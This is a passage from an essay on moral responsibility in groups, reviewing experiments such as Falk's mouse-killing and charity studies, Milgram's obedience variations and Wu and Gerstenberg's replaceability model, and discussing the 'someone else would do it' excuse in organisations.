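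Falk and colleagues explain the rise by what people believed about being pivotal. Suppose that saving eight mice is worth V euros to a subject, and that p is the chance that all seven others will refuse. Her own refusal saves the mice only in that case, so it is worth p × V to her on average. If she cares only about results, she should therefore refuse the €10 only if:

p × V > 10

If V is €40, she will refuse the money when she is sure of being pivotal. If she thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of being pivotal, refusing is worth only €4 to her and she will take the money.

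After the group members had chosen, they estimated p, and those who gave low estimates had taken the money much more often. The group members' estimates were far too high. About half put the chance at 10 per cent or more, but given how many people actually refused, it was about 0.2 per cent. Better-informed subjects would probably have saved even fewer mice. A few seem not to have been calculating, since 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that they could not be pivotal refused the money anyway. Like George the chemist, they gave up money to avoid taking part in a harm that they did not expect to prevent.

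The mice came from laboratories that had bred them for research, had no use for them and would have gassed them all. The subjects learned this only afterwards, so it cannot have affected their choices. But the experimenters defended the gassing partly by saying that it would have happened anyway. Unlike most people who say this, they could add that they had saved many of the mice.

### A donation that one person could destroy

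Falk and colleagues ran a second version with a charity for children with cancer. A subject deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity. A group of eight could send it €120, but only if all eight members gave up their €10. In some groups everyone chose at once, and in others the members chose in turn, knowing what the earlier ones had done. After the groups learned whether their donation had gone through, most subjects unexpectedly faced the same choice again. The table gives the percentage who kept the money.

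| Situation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7 | about 40 |
| Group of eight, choosing at once | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Group of eight, choosing in turn (everyone) | 72.1 | 86.3 |
| Group of eight, choosing in turn (first person only) | 43.3 | 76.7 |

The people who went first initially behaved much like people who decided alone. Most of them then found out that somebody after them had taken the money, and in the second round three quarters of the first movers took it. Repetition had almost no effect on people who decided alone, so the first movers probably changed their minds because they had discovered that others would not cooperate.

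The figure of 72.1 per cent makes the groups look worse than they were. In the first round, 153 people had their turn after someone else had already destroyed the donation, and 145 of them took the money. It is hard to see what they did wrong, since the charity had already lost everything it could lose. On John Gardner's account of complicity, they contributed to nothing. The other 87 people had their turn while the donation still existed, and only 28 of them (32 per cent) took the money, a smaller share than among people who decided alone. Yet 28 of the 30 groups gave nothing, because one member taking the money was enough to destroy the donation.

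Falk and colleagues also used the charity version to check whether people lower their estimates of p to excuse themselves. They asked 87 observers, who had no decision to make, to estimate the chance that a group member would be pivotal. On average, the observers' estimates were about the same as the members' own, so the members were probably sincere.

### Paying for uncertainty

In these experiments, the rules made people less pivotal. Falk and Szech (2016), in an earlier working paper with the same title, report that some people will give up money to make it less certain that they do harm. Each of 110 subjects chose the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that a mouse would die, and received that percentage of €20. Someone who chose 30 per cent received €6 and never learned what happened to the mouse.

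Of the subjects, 31.8 per cent chose a probability between the two extremes. They took longer to decide than the others, and reported more remorse than people who had the mouse killed for certain. Falk and Szech think that these subjects were torn between the money and the mouse, and wanted some of the money without feeling that they had killed anything. This may be right, but some subjects may simply have been compromising, since a person who chooses 30 per cent kills fewer mice on average than one who chooses 100.

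### Whether a norm defeats the excuse

In the mouse experiment, everyone could take the money at the same time, so one person's choice did not have to replace another's. This made the experiment more like the raid on Dresden than George's laboratory. Economists who study markets have tested the claim that "someone else will do it" more directly.

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments on whether people justify selfish choices with the "replacement excuse" that someone else would otherwise make them. They conclude that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm against an act limits the excuse's effect. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where there was no norm, people were more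 inclined to be selfish if someone else could otherwise take the opportunity. If that is true in general, the excuse should be weakest for clearly immoral jobs and strongest for disputed ones, such as working in oil or advertising.

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found that people were more willing to cause harm when others could cause it in their place. They set up markets in which five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one kind of market each person could trade only once, so a trader who held back reduced the number of trades. In another, traders could make the trades that others declined, so holding back saved no vaccines as long as others were willing. When the profits were tiny compared with the donation, 16 per cent of people in the first kind of market tried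 to trade, against 83 per cent in the second.

In a simpler choice, 841 of 1,022 participants called it socially inappropriate to take €1 instead of donating €1.50. The traders also judged trading about equally inappropriate in every kind of market, including the one where nearly all of them traded. They apparently made trades that they agreed were wrong.

A few unscrupulous people could have made all the trades in the unrestricted market, but 83 per cent of participants traded. Ziegler and colleagues also tried markets made up only of people with middling scruples, and these traded just as much. Traders whom the experimenters led to expect that many others would trade became more active. This supports the replacement explanation better than a correlation between beliefs and choices does, because the experimenters had changed the beliefs.

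Bartling and Özdemir used a different task from Ziegler and colleagues, and it is hard to say which difference between the tasks matters. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, describe the evidence as mixed and instead keep the situation the same, changing only what people read about it. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to make three choices, one of them between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train with much lower emissions. For some participants the choices had real consequences, either money for themselves or a donation to reduce emissions.

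Some people also read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. This made them more likely to choose the polluting option, especially for travel and clothing. Others read that if they did not take the flight, the seat might stay empty and be wasted, which had an even stronger effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that many people were glad of any reason to take the cheaper flight. The two sentences describe opposite outcomes, since a seat that someone else takes is not wasted. A person who had carefully worked out what would happen if she refused could not find both equally convincing.

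### Milgram's helpers

The subjects in the economists' experiments all did the same thing, but people in an organisation do different jobs. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied what happens when one person assists a harm that another inflicts.

Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments at Yale in the early 1960s and described them in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). An experimenter told the subject to give another man an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks, but he protested and cried out. In a standard version, 26 of 40 subjects went on to the highest voltage, 450 volts.

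In one variation a second actor pressed the switches, while the real subject did other jobs that kept the test going. This time 37 of the 40 subjects continued to the end, although they could all hear the man's protests and the scientist could not have punished anyone for leaving. The other three stopped, as critics of the cog-in-the-machine argument would hope.

Milgram's comparison does not show why so many more people continued. The subject's part was smaller and less unpleasant. Someone else was also willing to press the switches, so the subject may have thought that the shocks would go on without him. The results are also harder to interpret because some subjects suspected that the shocks were not real. When Milgram later asked his subjects, just over half said they had fully believed that the shocks were real.

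Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann (1974) ran an experiment with Australian students in which some subjects passed on orders to give shocks and others carried them out. Of those who passed on the orders, 54 per cent continued to the end, compared with 28 per cent of those who gave the shocks. Men were more obedient than women in both roles, and both sexes obeyed more often when relaying orders than when carrying them out.

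The people who gave the shocks received their orders second-hand, which may have made the orders easier to refuse, so the comfort of being an intermediary may not fully explain the gap. The finding is still worrying in light of the Eichmann judgment, in which the court held that responsibility generally increases further up the chain of command. Kilham and Mann's experiment suggests that people in the middle of the chain, who bear more responsibility on the court's view, may also find it easier to obey.

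Milgram also ran a version in which being one of several people helped the victim. The subject gave the shocks together with two actors, who refused one after the other to continue. Only 4 of 40 subjects went on to the end. Seeing colleagues refuse made it much easier for subjects to stop, whereas having a colleague give the shocks for them made it easier to continue.

### The shipbuilders

Other experiments ask people to judge someone else's part in an outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose that we hold a contributor less responsible the easier it would have been to replace her. In their example, a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor from one village build a ship together. Their contributions are equally necessary, but the village has three other carpenters and three other blacksmiths it could have asked, and only one other tailor.

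In their counterfactual replacement model, people imagine the contributor saying no and ask whether someone else would have stepped in. Suppose there are n other people who could do the job, and each would have agreed with probability p. The chance that all of them would have said no is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5, the carpenter's replaceability is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88, and the tailor's is 0.5. The model therefore predicts that people will hold the tailor more responsible for the ship. It also predicts that each additional possible replacement will matter less than the one before.

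In the first experiment, 50 people rated craftsmen's responsibility for a finished ship on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average ratings followed the model very closely. Craftsmen with more possible replacements received lower ratings. Later experiments confirmed that people considered how busy the replacements were as well as how many there were. But for 18 of the 50 people, the simple rule that all three craftsmen were equally responsible fit the ratings better. One participant explained that the ship needed all three professions, however many people were available.

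The fitted model predicts that people would assign about 88 points of responsibility to a craftsman whom nobody could have replaced, and about 60 to one whom somebody would certainly have replaced. So being replaceable removed roughly a third of a person's responsibility in their eyes. It would have to remove nearly all of it to support a defendant who says he bears little or no responsibility because someone else would have done his job.

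However, building a ship is a good outcome, and the ratings are closer to credit than to blame. Wu and Gerstenberg did not test bad outcomes, but they predict that people would blame someone less for a harm the more likely another person would have been to do the same. In their example, a woman asks one of her three neighbours to water her plants while she is away, but he forgets and the plants die. They think he seems somewhat less responsible if the other two would also have forgotten.

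The prediction is plausible for plants but less so for murder. People may think that a murderer deserves full blame however many others had applied for the job. Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge that people tend to blame more extremely than they praise. Part of their evidence about harm comes from an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech, in which people were more willing to let a mouse die in a market than when deciding alone. Ziegler and colleagues report that the results of this experiment are contested. It compared repeated decisions in a market with a single decision made alone, and the difference disappeared when other researchers had people make both kinds of decision repeatedly. This objection applies less to the charity experiment, because repetition hardly changed what people did alone.

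### The decider and the implementer

Wu and Gerstenberg also cite *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, by Ana Gantman and colleagues (2020), as evidence about harm. Participants read about a disastrous oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it. They held the company that made the decisions more responsible than the one that installed the rig.

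Gantman and colleagues also tested whether people judge implementers in moral terms. Earlier research had found that people blame someone who knowingly causes a bad side effect but do not praise someone who knowingly causes a good one. Gantman and colleagues found this pattern in judgements about deciders but not about implementers, and concluded that people judge an implementer's conduct less in moral terms than a decider's.

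Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that people may see an implementer as easier to replace, since a decider whose first choice refuses can usually recruit someone else. But deciders also choose the goal, often know more than implementers, and could have stopped the whole project. Any of these might explain the difference, and the judges in Jerusalem would have thought them better reasons than replaceability. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to include an implementer who was hard to replace and a decider who was easy to replace.

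The participants were reading about strangers and had nothing at stake, whereas McKinsey's consultants drew the same distinction in their own favour when they said that they did execution and not policy.

### Handing over responsibility, or believing in the cause

Milgram thought his subjects had entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. He still has a conscience, but he judges himself by how well he does what the authority expects. On this account, a person who helps while someone else presses the switches finds it especially easy to feel that the result has nothing to do with him.

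The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's subjects did not hand over their responsibility to the experimenter. They argue that people go along with an authority when they identify with its cause, and that Milgram's subjects helped because they believed in science and thought they were contributing to it. They call this engaged followership. Eichmann's later biographers describe him in a similar way, whereas Arendt portrayed him as a man who did not think.

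Some of their best evidence concerns the phrases the scientist used when a subject hesitated. The mildest asked him to continue, and another told him that the experiment required it. Only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, nobody who heard that phrase continued. If people were merely obeying, they should have responded best to the order.

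This is not conclusive, because the scientist used the order only on people who had already resisted several times. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) therefore gave each participant only one of the phrases, and asked them to apply insulting words to increasingly harmless groups of people. Appeals to science were better than orders at keeping people going. Choosing insults is very different from giving a screaming man 450 volts, but the result counts against the idea that people simply do as they are told.

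Milgram's own figures do not fit his explanation very well. After the experiment he asked subjects to divide responsibility for the victim's suffering between the scientist, the victim and themselves. Those who had obeyed gave the scientist about 38 per cent, almost exactly as much as those who had refused. But they gave themselves 36 per cent, compared with 48 per cent among the refusers, and gave the victim about twice as much as the refusers did. So the obedient subjects did take less responsibility, but they shifted it to the victim rather than the scientist. They may have been justifying themselves afterwards, so the figures are weak evidence of what they felt during the experiment.

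The evidence seems somewhat stronger for Haslam and Reicher's explanation, though each explanation could be true of some people. Neither supports the cog-in-the-machine argument. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the helper supported the enterprise, which is what Arendt thought an adult's obedience amounted to. If Milgram is right, the helper did feel like an instrument but could still have left.

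### Why feeling less responsible is not the same as being so

A subject who feels less responsible in a group may be mistaken. This is clearest in the market experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, where people made trades they themselves called inappropriate. If they are right about the norm, their behaviour is not evidence that trading was acceptable, only that it took little to get them to trade.

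Wu and Gerstenberg gave half the participants in their first experiment a machine made of gears instead of a team of craftsmen. Like the participants who judged the craftsmen, they gave lower ratings to a gear that was easy to replace. Nobody blames a gear, so they cannot have been rating moral responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge this and describe their model as one of causal responsibility. Deciding whether a person did wrong also requires asking about their knowledge, intentions and alternatives, which gears do not have.

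What most people think is still relevant to philosophy. Williams relied on his readers' reactions to George and Jim, and the cog argument's unstated premise, that a person answers only for harms she could control or affect, gets much of its appeal from looking like common sense. The shipbuilder ratings are some evidence that common sense does not include this premise, because people gave a good deal of responsibility even to craftsmen who would easily have been replaced. Surveys can weaken an appeal to common sense in this way, but they cannot replace philosophical argument, because if the ratings had come out the other way, a defender of Kutz or Gardner could have replied that most people were wrong.

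A better defence based on Milgram's results is that if 37 out of 40 ordinary men would have gone on helping, stopping must have been hard, and perhaps we should blame people less for failing at something hard. Most of those who condemn such a person would probably have done the same. This is a good reason to be modest when blaming people, but it does not make what they did right or show that they had no choice. Men of the same sort did stop when they saw two colleagues refuse.

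The subjects in these experiments also had less reason to refuse, and less to lose by refusing, than people in real organisations. Most of the harms were small or, in Milgram's case, faked. Everyone could go home within an hour or two with no effect on their career. An employee may have a family to support, but unlike Milgram's subjects, she also has months to think about what she is doing.

### How organisations make the excuse

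The experiments are better evidence about organisations than about individuals. Each experimenter got similar people to behave differently by dividing a task or a decision among them in different ways, and an employer can do the same.

Falk and Szech calculated how much an organisation that wanted the mice dead would save by having people decide in groups. When people decided alone, it had to pay €10 for each dead mouse. When they decided in groups of eight, the average price fell to €5.86, because every mouse died but the organisation paid only the members who took the money. It needed only one willing person in each group, so it did not have to persuade the reluctant members.

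If instead all eight members had to agree before the mice could die, and 58.6 per cent of people still took the money, all eight would do so in only about 1.4 per cent of groups. More people might take the money under this rule, though, expecting someone else to refuse. Whoever writes the rule can therefore have more influence on the result than anyone who votes under it.

Firing squads are a real example. Several soldiers shoot at the same moment, although one would be enough, and often one of them has a blank cartridge without knowing it. Each can then think that the prisoner would have died without him, and that perhaps he did not fire a real bullet. This arrangement exists to make the shooting easier for the soldiers and does nothing for the prisoner.

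Milgram drew a similar lesson from his helpers. He thought a competent manager of a destructive bureaucracy could arrange for only the most callous people to do the violence themselves, while everyone else does supporting jobs. The manager may not intend this, since companies divide up work for efficiency whether they make land mines or washing machines. But a manager who knows how dividing the work affects people's judgement, and uses that effect, is responsible for more than his own share of the work.

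Falk and colleagues advise organisations to make each person's responsibility clear if they want their members to behave well. A firm could record who recommended a project, or require everyone who works on it to sign a statement of its purpose. The McKinsey analyst would probably have thought harder about her spreadsheet if it had gone to the sales representatives with her name on it.

An employee can learn very little from feeling like a cog, because she would feel the same in a harmless company with the same division of labour. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid Enron's losses before it collapsed in 2001 and later went to prison, seems to have understood this. He said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".
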